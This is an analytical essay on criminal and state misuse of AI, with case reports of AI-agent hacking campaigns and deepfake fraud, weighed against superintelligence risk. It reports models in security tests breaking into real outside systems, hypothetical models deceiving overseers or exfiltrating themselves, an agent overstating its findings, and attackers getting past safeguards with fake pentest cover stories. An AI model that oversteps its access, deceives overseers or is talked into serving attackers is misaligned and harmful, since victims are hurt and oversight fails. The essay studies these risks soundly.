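# Criminal and state misuse of AI, and what it shows about superintelligence risk

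## What AI misuse is and why it is linked to superintelligence

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Examples include a fraudster using a chatbot to write letters in a bank's name and a security service using one to search private messages for dissidents. Companies that sell AI models now publish accounts of the misuse they catch. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its chapters cover hacking, propaganda, surveillance, scams, conventional weapons and biology.

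Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work, and nobody has built it. People mainly fear that someone will use it against others, or that it will lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Researchers were already linking criminal uses of AI to far more capable systems in 2018, and developers do so today, although a crime such as writing a fraudulent letter seems far removed from either danger. Whether the link is sound depends on what the record of misuse contains and what kind of link is meant.

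### Misuse, accident and misalignment

AI misuse is harm that a user intends and causes with the help of AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) classifies harms by whose intention is behind them because the remedies differ. A developer can block a hostile user, but that doesn't fix a faulty system. The paper's example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Its example of an accident, which it calls a mistake, is an AI system that runs a power grid without information that a line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a blackout.

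Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that confidently gives its human overseers wrong answers that pass their checks, even though the system has information showing they are wrong. They also distinguish structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault.

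Their definition counts something as misuse only if the user acts against the developer's intent. This excludes a government that builds its own system to hunt dissidents, because the government is the developer. The wider definition above includes this case, but its application can still be disputed, since a state that watches its citizens will usually say its purpose is protection.

Real events do not always fit one category. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this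 to a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner. No criminal took part, so this was not misuse. It was partly an accident, because the network was misconfigured, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames two alignment problems as well as poor operational security: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Such events seem rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many from outside security testing, and found no further case of similar severity.

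Suppose a thief tells an AI system to get money out of a company by whatever means it finds, then leaves it unsupervised. The system breaks in and, along the way, disables a service that a hospital depends on, which the thief never intended. The break-in is clearly misuse. The damage to the hospital is an accident if the system had no information about that dependence, but it is closer to misalignment if the system had the information and continued against what even the thief would have wanted.

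This case is hypothetical, as is one from Shah and colleagues in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also allows that misuse could enable misalignment. The broad order in the thief's case matters because it leaves the choice of means to the system, and a more capable system has more means to choose from.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that progress on alignment may make misuse easier, and that researchers have almost universally overlooked this. A system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a criminal too, unless something else stops it. Slowing a race between developers, however, should reduce both misalignment and misuse, and the paper does not conclude that every remedy involves a trade-off between them.

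### Who misuses AI, and against what

A threat actor is a person, group or state body that carries out or prepares an attack. Anthropic's 2026 account lists politically motivated individuals, financially motivated criminals, commercial spyware vendors, suspected state-sponsored groups and state propaganda institutions. These actors probably want different things from AI. A lone offender lacks skills and helpers, whereas an intelligence agency has plenty of both and may mostly want to get more done with its existing staff.

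The usual map of what they attack comes from Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, from universities, think tanks, civil society and the AI company OpenAI, wrote it after a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They looked about five years ahead and divided the field into three domains:

- The digital domain covers attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems.
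- The physical domain covers attacks on people and infrastructure, for example with drones.
- The political domain covers threats to a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and freely and to make policy legitimately. Mass surveillance and targeted propaganda both belong here.

The co-authors acknowledged that the domains overlap. Someone who hacks a machine that moves can injure people with it, and may have a political motive. They deliberately excluded some topics, including mass unemployment and races between developers who mean no harm. They were forecasting, and knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they cautioned that investigators often cannot tell AI from human labour or simple automation. Later case reports have documented such attacks.

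### The three changes that the 2018 report expected

The paper's argument is based on several properties of AI. AI is dual use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. For example, a program that finds software flaws can help someone fix them or break in. AI can be cheaper or faster than human labour, and once a system can do a task, it can be scaled up with more computing power or more copies. It can also surpass human ability. It puts distance between attacker and victim, spreads quickly because people can copy software, and has weaknesses of its own.

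They therefore expected existing threats to expand. Spear phishing, the use of deceptive messages tailored to one victim, used to take skilled labour because somebody had to pick the target, study the target's contacts and write something plausible. Automating part of that work lets more people do it, lets practised attackers do it more often, and makes it worthwhile to target people who previously weren't worth the effort. The attacker may not need to speak the victim's language. Brundage and colleagues thought people might also become more willing to carry out attacks, because anonymity lowers the fear of getting caught and distance reduces empathy.

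They also expected new threats. Some are attacks that people could not carry out unaided, such as convincingly imitating a particular person's voice or steering every drone in a large swarm at once. Others exploit the AI that other people rely on. A self-driving car may misread a slightly altered picture of a stop sign that any human driver would recognize, and if many machines run the same system, one attack can make them all fail at once.

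Finally, the co-authors expected typical attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. Attackers had long faced a trade-off between sending a crude message to a million people and sending a careful one to a few. Cheap automated tailoring weakens that trade-off by making careful attacks possible on a large scale.

All of this was conditional on nobody developing adequate defences. The properties that help attackers also help the people who run spam filters and search for malicious software, and Brundage and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more in the long run.

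### Uplift

A criminal who succeeded with AI might have succeeded without it. Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the other tools available to that actor. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats it as a subtraction:

*uplift = risk with the AI system in use and its safeguards in place − risk that existed anyway*

In a hypothetical example, a gang defrauds 100 people a year using search engines, telephones and scripts bought from other criminals. With an AI model, it defrauds 130. The uplift is 30 victims, although a case report could truthfully describe all 130 as victims of AI-assisted fraud. If the gang would have reached 130 without the model, the uplift would be zero.

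The gain can come in several forms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims. Anthropic's investigators look at speed, scale and depth. They can see what an actor did with Claude, but they have to estimate what the same actor would have done without it.

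Experiments can help separate what the AI system contributes from what the person contributes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people working with the AI system. Testing the system alone helps identify cases where the person merely passes on what the model produced. These cases matter for arguments about superintelligence because a person using such a system could contribute nothing but the wish to do harm.

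In studies that measure uplift from AI, it is hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that search engines now have AI built in, and that participants in this group can use a commercial chatbot at home. Either would tend to improve the group's results and make the measured uplift too small.

Choosing the wrong baseline can also hide risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing a new model only with models already on the market. If each release raises the risk by a tenth over the one before, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6, but each comparison shows an increase of only a tenth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines marginal risk as the risk a model adds to that from "existing models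 or other technologies", so measuring marginal risk can lead to this problem.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies improvement, which the evidence does not always support. An attacker who trusts a model's bad advice may do worse than one who doesn't use a model.

### Agents, open-weight models and safeguards

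An AI agent is a model set up to carry out many steps towards a goal by using tools, with little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers and leaves the work to the user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what an agent may do. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that threat actors were increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems made up of several agents.

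Safeguards are the refusals, automated filters, monitoring and account bans meant to prevent misuse. Developers layer them because they expect each to fail sometimes. Shah and colleagues describe training a model to refuse harmful requests, running separate programs that flag suspicious use, and limiting dangerous abilities to vetted customers. A developer may also set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it commits to stronger protections.

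Attackers are more likely to get past an AI system's safeguards if they keep trying. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, which they surely are not, each would have only about a 7% chance of success.

Most of these protections assume that the model runs on the developer's computers. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and run it without the developer's supervision. Bengio and colleagues credit such models with real benefits, particularly for researchers and businesses with little money. However, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and it can run with nobody monitoring it. In late 2025 the *International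 AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If the gap stays that small, supervising the strongest models gives defenders only months before open-weight models catch up.

### The claim under examination

Brundage and colleagues ended by looking past their five-year horizon. They suggested that highly capable systems that take little expertise to use might one day have a "just add your own goals" property. Whoever directed such systems could then use them to do damage of an unprecedented kind and scale. Anthropic made a similar link in 2026, writing that the risks of its models will increase with their capabilities unless developers and society's defenders act.

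The claim examined here is that present misuse of AI is a precursor of the danger from superintelligence, whether a person directs such a system to do harm or people lose control of it. "Precursor" may mean an early instance, a contributing cause or a source of information. Someone can accept the claim in one of these senses and reject it in the other two, and evidence for it in one sense may not support it in the others.

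To call present misuse an early instance of the later danger is to say that it is the same thing on a smaller scale. That claim needs evidence that the mechanism stays the same as systems improve: a person has a harmful aim, a system serves it, and defences fail. Deliberate misuse of a superintelligence fits this description fairly well, but loss of control fits it badly. Cases of obedient models helping thieves are not small losses of control, however many there are, because the thief stayed in charge each time. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests, which involved no thief, are closer to loss of control.

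Misuse can contribute to the risk from superintelligence without resembling it. Spies might steal a powerful model, or a government alarmed by a rival's AI-assisted hacking might rush its own systems into service with less testing. Misuse could also lower the later danger if an early scare led to better defences. To show either effect, researchers would have to trace each step from the misuse to the later risk and establish what would have happened otherwise, which case reports seldom attempt.

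Misuse could also be informative even if it is neither a small version of the later danger nor a cause of it. People can observe how safeguards fail against determined opponents, how fast abilities spread, and how long institutions take to respond. Applying these lessons to superintelligence requires evidence that they carry over from weaker systems to much stronger ones. Shah and colleagues base their plans on a similar assumption, which they call approximate continuity, that general capabilities will not jump sharply while the computing power and research effort behind them grow gradually. They do not assume that progress will be slow in calendar time, so a sound lesson might still come too late to use. They also plan only for the next several steps in scale and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

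## Case reports of hacking with AI

Most of what the public knows about AI in real break-ins comes from threat reports that AI developers and security firms publish about attacks they have investigated. Most of the reports discussed here are by Anthropic, whose models many of the attackers used, and Google, which sells its own models and investigates intrusions for victims. Their reports leave little doubt that criminals and spies now hand large parts of an attack to AI agents. It is harder to establish how much the attackers gained by doing so, mainly because of how investigators produce such reports.

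### How a threat report is made

A developer's investigation of an attack begins with its own records. Anyone who uses Claude in an attack sends requests to Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic's investigators can examine much of what the attacker asked for and what the model did in response. They link accounts that seem to belong together, give each operator a label beginning with GTG (for "Generative Threat Group"), and compare the pattern of activity with public reporting to work out who the operator is. Then they ban the accounts, adjust the safeguards and share what they learned with authorities and other companies.

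A security firm more often starts with a victim's network or a server the attacker left exposed. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its May 2026 report on intrusions investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, on activity involving Google's Gemini models, and on its own research. Investigators who arrive after a break-in can see what the intruder touched, but they rarely have the intruder's exchanges with a model, so they may have to infer from leftover code that the intruder used AI.

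Anthropic can no longer observe an attacker who switches to a competitor's model or runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) suggests that its cases probably reflect patterns across all the leading models. That is plausible, but one company's records can't confirm it.

The publisher also picks the cases. Anthropic states that those in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. Several of these attackers ran AI agents for days at a time, but the report doesn't show what share of all attackers work that way. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, nobody in the report had used Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, so the other cases show only what people did with weaker ones.

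The same investigators also estimate uplift. They wrote, for instance, that several of the campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. They work for companies with products to sell. *Google* (Mancini, 2026), a news story for The Hill, describes how Google promoted its own AI defence product alongside its November warning. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, since reports of crimes committed with Claude embarrass the company but also advertise Claude's abilities.

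Some details in a single report are better supported than others. A developer can confirm from its logs that a model ran a command and received a file. Other details come from the attackers, who may be boasting. Anthropic marks some of these details as claims and labels the ransom notes in its 2025 report as simulated examples.

### What AI did at each stage of an attack

Between them, the attackers in the cases below used AI at every stage of an attack, from choosing a target to taking data or doing damage, but few used it for the whole attack.

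An operator typically started with a broad aim or a list of organisations. AI agents then scanned internet-facing systems, gathered public information about employees, and ranked the results by how promising they looked. To get in, the agents tried stolen passwords, prepared phishing messages and websites, or wrote code to exploit a software flaw. Once inside, they mapped the network and looked for passwords that would give them access to more of it. When a step failed, an agent could read the error and try something else, which an ordinary script cannot do unless its author foresaw the problem.

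Some attackers also used AI to disguise their malware from security software. Late in an attack, the agents copied out data and sorted it. Sorting used to be slow, because a thief might have to search a million stolen files for the valuable ones. In extortion cases, AI then helped set the ransom and write the threat.

According to Anthropic, the attackers remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Their involvement in the other steps varied widely. Some used Claude as an engineering assistant and carried out the attack themselves. Others had it run commands on a victim's network while they approved each target, and a few left groups of agents to work on several victims for hours or days.

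Attacks in which AI had more autonomy were not reliably more harmful. Anthropic's investigators note that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Letting agents run by themselves mainly saved the attackers labour and let them attack more victims at once.

### The extortion campaign of August 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal it labelled GTG-2002 had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the victims. The criminal demanded money and threatened to publish the data, instead of locking the victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do. Over about a month the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

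Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal operate inside the networks, and extracted personal, medical and financial records. It also analysed each victim's finances to suggest a ransom. The ransom notes gave deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic says elsewhere in its report that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000.

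The criminal wrote standing instructions for Claude Code, including a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic nevertheless believes the agent made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take and how to word the demands. When the first attempts to hide malicious software from security products failed, the agent supplied alternatives.

Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of a whole criminal team. Its report supports this fairly well for the amount of work done, since one operator would struggle to handle 17 victims in a month without help. The results are much less clear, because Anthropic qualifies the number of victims with "potentially" and gives the ransom demands without saying whether anyone paid.

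### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Three months later Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The operators used Claude Code to attack roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

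That percentage describes how the work was divided, and is a poor guide to how much AI contributed to the outcome. A person who picks the target and decides when to move from scouting to breaking in may make only a handful of choices, but the rest of the operation depends on those choices. The operators also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

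Several security researchers doubted the account within days. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, meaning the addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let outsiders search their own networks for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers were getting these models to do things that nobody else could. Critics also pointed out that few of the thirty attempts had succeeded and that the attackers had used ordinary tools.

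Anthropic had already acknowledged the last point, describing the tools as mostly open-source. Apostol, who regarded the attack as a watershed, likewise wrote in *The Rise of Autonomous Cyber Operations* that the agent had combined open-source tools with known vulnerabilities. Apostol was impressed instead by the attack's speed, which Anthropic had at first misstated. It wrote that the system made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

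Later publications answered some of the criticism. Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators of compromise for several of the cases, and said that the way of working it had described in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. But this is still Anthropic supporting its own earlier account. Google's findings from the second half of 2026 are stronger support because they draw on different victims and evidence. They make it much more plausible that agents can do most of the work in an intrusion, though they can't confirm the figure of 80 to 90% for the one Anthropic described in November 2025.

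### A zero-day made with AI

Both 2025 campaigns relied on weaknesses that defenders could in principle have fixed. A zero-day, by contrast, is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch is available. Finding zero-days has traditionally taken rare expertise, so attackers pay well for them.

On 11 May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that a criminal group planned to use it in a mass campaign to get around two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. Google did not think the group had used Gemini, according to the news site SOFX, and Google's AI agent Big Sleep helped detect the exploit.

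The case matters because finding an unknown flaw is closer to a new ability than faster scanning is, at least for a group that could not have found the flaw without AI. Nobody has shown that this was such a group. Google's conclusion that AI helped make the exploit is also a judgement, since its investigators had the exploit but not the developer's records. There is no known damage. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says Google stopped the attack before it started, while Digital Watch says the discovery "may have prevented" the campaign. The more cautious wording seems right, because an attacker can drop a plan for many reasons.

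The May report also described more experimental uses. State-linked groups from China and North Korea were using AI to look for software flaws. A malicious Android program, which the security company ESET had first identified in February, sent descriptions of a phone's screen to a Gemini model and received instructions to tap and swipe in return. This let the program navigate a phone without its author planning each step.

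### Anthropic's cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report has the most detailed set of cases so far. The investigators found similar methods in cases involving state espionage, organised theft, a group that included two students, and a lone political activist.

The espionage case involves an operator labelled GTG-20006. Anthropic considers the evidence consistent with public reporting that links this operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The investigators counted more than 20 target organisations, mainly ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's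 vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built.

The operator's larger thefts included more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies, all from a government technology authority in North Africa. The operator also took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels to reach particular travellers. Microsoft had published its own findings on the hotel method in July 2026, so this part of the case has a second source.

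In the GTG-20006 operation, AI agents monitored whether security products were detecting the operator's malicious programs and rebuilt any that were detected. Normally, once security companies update their products to detect a malicious program, the attacker has to spend time and money building another. Anthropic wrote that this automation shifts the burden back to defenders and that attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond. People still made each targeting decision but otherwise intervened mainly to refine the workflows. Some scheduled jobs, including one that collected files from victims' cloud storage, ran without anyone involved.

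The second case, GTG-50014, concerns several criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data on a large scale and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them, a French speaker, automated a search of 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that had been left exposed. Most of the confirmed break-ins associated with this person used credentials found this way.

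One of these attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a further theft from that provider, AI agents did nearly all of the work, and login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers were taken in about 34 hours. Anthropic's investigators think the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from, because they gave the agents a general goal and left the details to them.

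The affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They also got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though this doesn't show that they stole those records. They claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes, which Anthropic reports only as a claim. If true, this would be the only one of these four cases in which a hacker gained control of physical equipment. The affiliates worked fast but could be careless, and the French-speaking one left a server address and several account credentials exposed.

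GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates in computing. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

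This group went furthest in automating research. It had agents examine security products and network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in one major security product in its own laboratory. A separate set of 13 agents collected public military and government material on a schedule. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation and found that the collection matched state priorities, but it does not say that a state ran it.

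Anthropic also writes that the group's hands-on work concerned only victims inside China. That is hard to reconcile with the theft from the Southeast Asian agency, unless automated workflows carried out the theft without human involvement. Either way, the group seems to have been less successful abroad than a list of fifty targets around the world suggests.

The fourth case, GTG-50029, best supports the idea that AI makes an individual powerful. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The activist paid for none of the AI and ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from legitimate customers. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked and stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors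 and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. About 140,000 records from a campaign management platform included people's political opinions.

With Claude's help, the activist also found a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, and exploited it on at least four sites. The activist then built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, and published it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people associated with the targeted political movement. Those people can't recover their privacy by changing a password. Two thirds of the targets appear to have kept the activist out, but the report does not explain what protected them.

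### Agents in live intrusions

Google's reports from the autumn of 2026, the first of which appeared on 8 September, describe similar methods from the defenders' side. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Mandiant's investigators found that a suspected criminal had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some prepared instructions. In under six hours, not counting the earlier break-in, the agents collected thousands of credentials belonging to third parties and dealt with technical problems without an operator. According to ITPro, Google considers such speed and scale usually typical of larger groups with more resources.

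In August, attackers used language models in a campaign against hundreds of organisations that were customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software. The models tested known flaws and compiled lists of targets. By the end of October, such intrusions were common enough that Google and Mandiant published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), guidance for defenders on attackers who repurpose AI frameworks built for security testing.

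Google reported on 16 November that its researchers had found an exposed server running a system they called exploit_agent, which watched for updates to widely used software. The system compared the old and new versions to find the flaw that the update fixed, wrote an exploit, and launched it against organisations that had not yet installed the update. Stolen data on the server suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or state.

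Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe the hackers' attack was the first run by AI from end to end. Otto also quotes a narrower statement from Google, that the attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human in the loop. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first example her group had identified of an attacker automating the work from finding a flaw to gaining access. Somebody still built the system, gave it access to AI models and presumably planned to use the stolen data.

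Google's other statements also suggest that people are still involved in the attacks. Mancini reports that attackers have reached Stage 5 on the company's scale of AI threats, in which AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is involved. InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news story, reports that Google expected simple attacks that need little or no human involvement within three months, and complex ones that run through almost the entire attack lifecycle within six. This forecast suggests that Google did not think fully autonomous attacks, in the ordinary sense, had already arrived.

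"First" is doubtful for another reason. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* states that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an autonomous AI attack on 13 August 2026. Tenable, which sells security products, groups this attack with six other incidents. The group includes AI systems that escaped their containment as well as systems that attackers deployed, so not all seven incidents are cases of misuse.

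Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked. The tools often leave traces that a security team can recognise, and some of the exploits they write do not work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most were useless and probably AI-generated. These failures are somewhat reassuring, but an attacker who can easily produce hundreds of attempts may need only one that works.

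Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well explain part of the rise, but the count cannot show how much. It includes only the zero-days that somebody noticed, and defenders have also been using AI to look for them. One busy group can also easily inflate a single month's figure.

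### Whether skill still separates states from individuals

Anthropic concluded from its September cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It wrote that state-sponsored groups and criminals now differ mainly in intent, because AI gives both access to the same advanced capabilities.

OpenAI had reached a more modest conclusion in October 2025. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which drew on accounts the company had banned, found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining novel offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. That finding predates all of the 2026 cases, but a later assessment from Google suggests that it still mostly holds. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in November 2026 that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed problems, but with much greater speed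 and scale.

Anthropic's investigators agree, writing later in the same report that the attacks themselves are familiar and that none depended on an entirely novel technique. They think attacks have become cheaper because attackers can delegate the labour that used to set well-funded operations apart. Since the likely reward from a victim stays about the same, cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to target organisations that were not worth attacking before. This closely matches the 2018 prediction by Brundage and colleagues that existing threats would expand.

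So the companies disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest. Familiar methods can still have new consequences when attackers use them faster. An organisation that used to have a week to install an update may now have a day, and so suffer a break-in it would once have avoided, even if the attacker's methods would not have surprised a competent hacker in 2020.

The zero-days are the main challenge to the view that AI only speeds up hacking. The activist found an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the Changsha group confirmed several in a security product, and Google attributes another to criminals working with AI. Hackers looked for flaws before AI, so all of this could be described as the old method done faster. But if someone could never have found a flaw alone, AI did more than speed up their work. To decide between the two descriptions, we would need to know what these people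 could do unaided, and the reports contain little information about that.

The available details suggest that the individuals were not beginners. The Changsha group included computing students, one of whom was seeking work in offensive security. The French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate ran a large and fairly elaborate data operation. The activist developed a custom scanning tool and a search platform, and although Claude may have written much of the code, somebody had to know what to ask for. Anthropic's 2025 report, however, describes people with few technical skills who used AI to develop ransomware, which it says would previously have taken years of training. That is better evidence that AI can replace skill, but producing ransomware is far less demanding than running a state espionage campaign.

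The Russian case also differs from the ShinyHunters thefts in ways that the volume of stolen data doesn't show. GTG-20006 reached particular officials through the hotels they stayed in, maintained tools for computers and phones, and consistently sought drone technology across many victims. The ShinyHunters affiliates mostly took whatever they could from victims who had left systems open. The activist was more selective, choosing political targets and looking for the logins of one media outlet's editorial staff. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an "edge" in sophisticated, long-running operations against chosen targets, while AI lowers the cost of work for which smaller criminal groups might once have needed a specialist. The Russian and ShinyHunters cases fit his description better than they fit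 the claim that only intent now separates states from smaller criminal groups, but the activist's campaign gives that claim some support.

Anthropic's investigators also say that they can no longer treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an attack, and this claim is better supported. One activist with stolen access to AI got into 14 organisations and built a working surveillance tool from the results. An analyst who saw only the victims' networks could easily have suspected an intelligence service.

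A person set the goal in every one of these cases, so they are better evidence about deliberate misuse of a superintelligence than about loss of control. But the attackers gave up control over more and more of the intermediate steps because it saved them work, and some no longer understood the networks their agents were operating in. None of the reports describes an agent turning against the attacker who deployed it, but such a case could easily go unreported, because an attacker who doesn't understand what the agents are doing is unlikely to notice when they do something unintended.

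## Case reports of fraud with AI

Fraudsters have to persuade people to hand over money. Language models write fluent messages in dozens of languages, so fraud ought to be one of the crimes they help most. AI companies and prosecutors have described many gangs that use language models, mostly to translate and to keep conversations going. It is much less clear how much more money the gangs take as a result, partly because AI companies can see the messages but not the payments.

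### The stages of a scam

A scammer has to find victims, win their trust and take their money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls these stages the "ping", "zing" and "sting". In a fourth stage, laundering, someone moves the money through other accounts so that investigators lose track of it. AI companies seldom see this stage.

Gangs find victims by sending text messages at random or buying social media adverts aimed at a particular group. Language models write the text and can help decide whom to approach. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a member of a Russian-language hacking forum had used Claude to sort data that malware had stolen from people's computers, and to profile the owners by the websites they visited.

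In fraud, AI has the most uses in winning the victim's trust. A language model can play a character for weeks, image generators can forge a passport or a legal notice, and other programs can clone a particular person's voice. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered video, audio or images in which a person appears to say or do something they never did.

False identities can help at several stages of a fraud. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had launched a working service that sold synthetic identities (invented people) and had built parts of it with Claude. The report's details of this case are copied word for word from another case, a shop that checked and resold stolen payment cards, so little is known about the identity service beyond its existence.

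The victim still has to pay into an account or digital wallet that the gang controls. None of the cases below includes evidence that criminals used AI to launder the proceeds. OpenAI's investigators also think that, however much AI the scammers use, a scam's success depends heavily on how it reaches people, for example through well-targeted adverts.

### Impersonating executives

In 2024, fraudsters took about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup after an employee joined a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The best-documented similar case since then is a US indictment announced on 5 November 2026. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that prosecutors accuse three people of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers.

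The alleged fraud relied on impersonating a chief executive and then a lawyer. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes an October 2024 email in which someone posing as the chief executive of a New York investment bank told an employee about a deal. The email came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) argues that the fakes did not need to be perfect, because the victims' staff could release money on the basis of a plausible phone call, and the supposed lawyer's call discouraged them from verifying the first one.

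Heaton lists reported losses of about $11.5 million at a British technology company, $5.2 million at a Florida pet food company, nearly $5 million at a Missouri hospital system and about $4.6 million at a Massachusetts mutual fund company. Together these make up about a fifth of the total. These are all still allegations. Police arrested the three men in Spain and Britain between June and September 2026, and the United States is seeking their extradition. Lawyers for one of them deny the charges.

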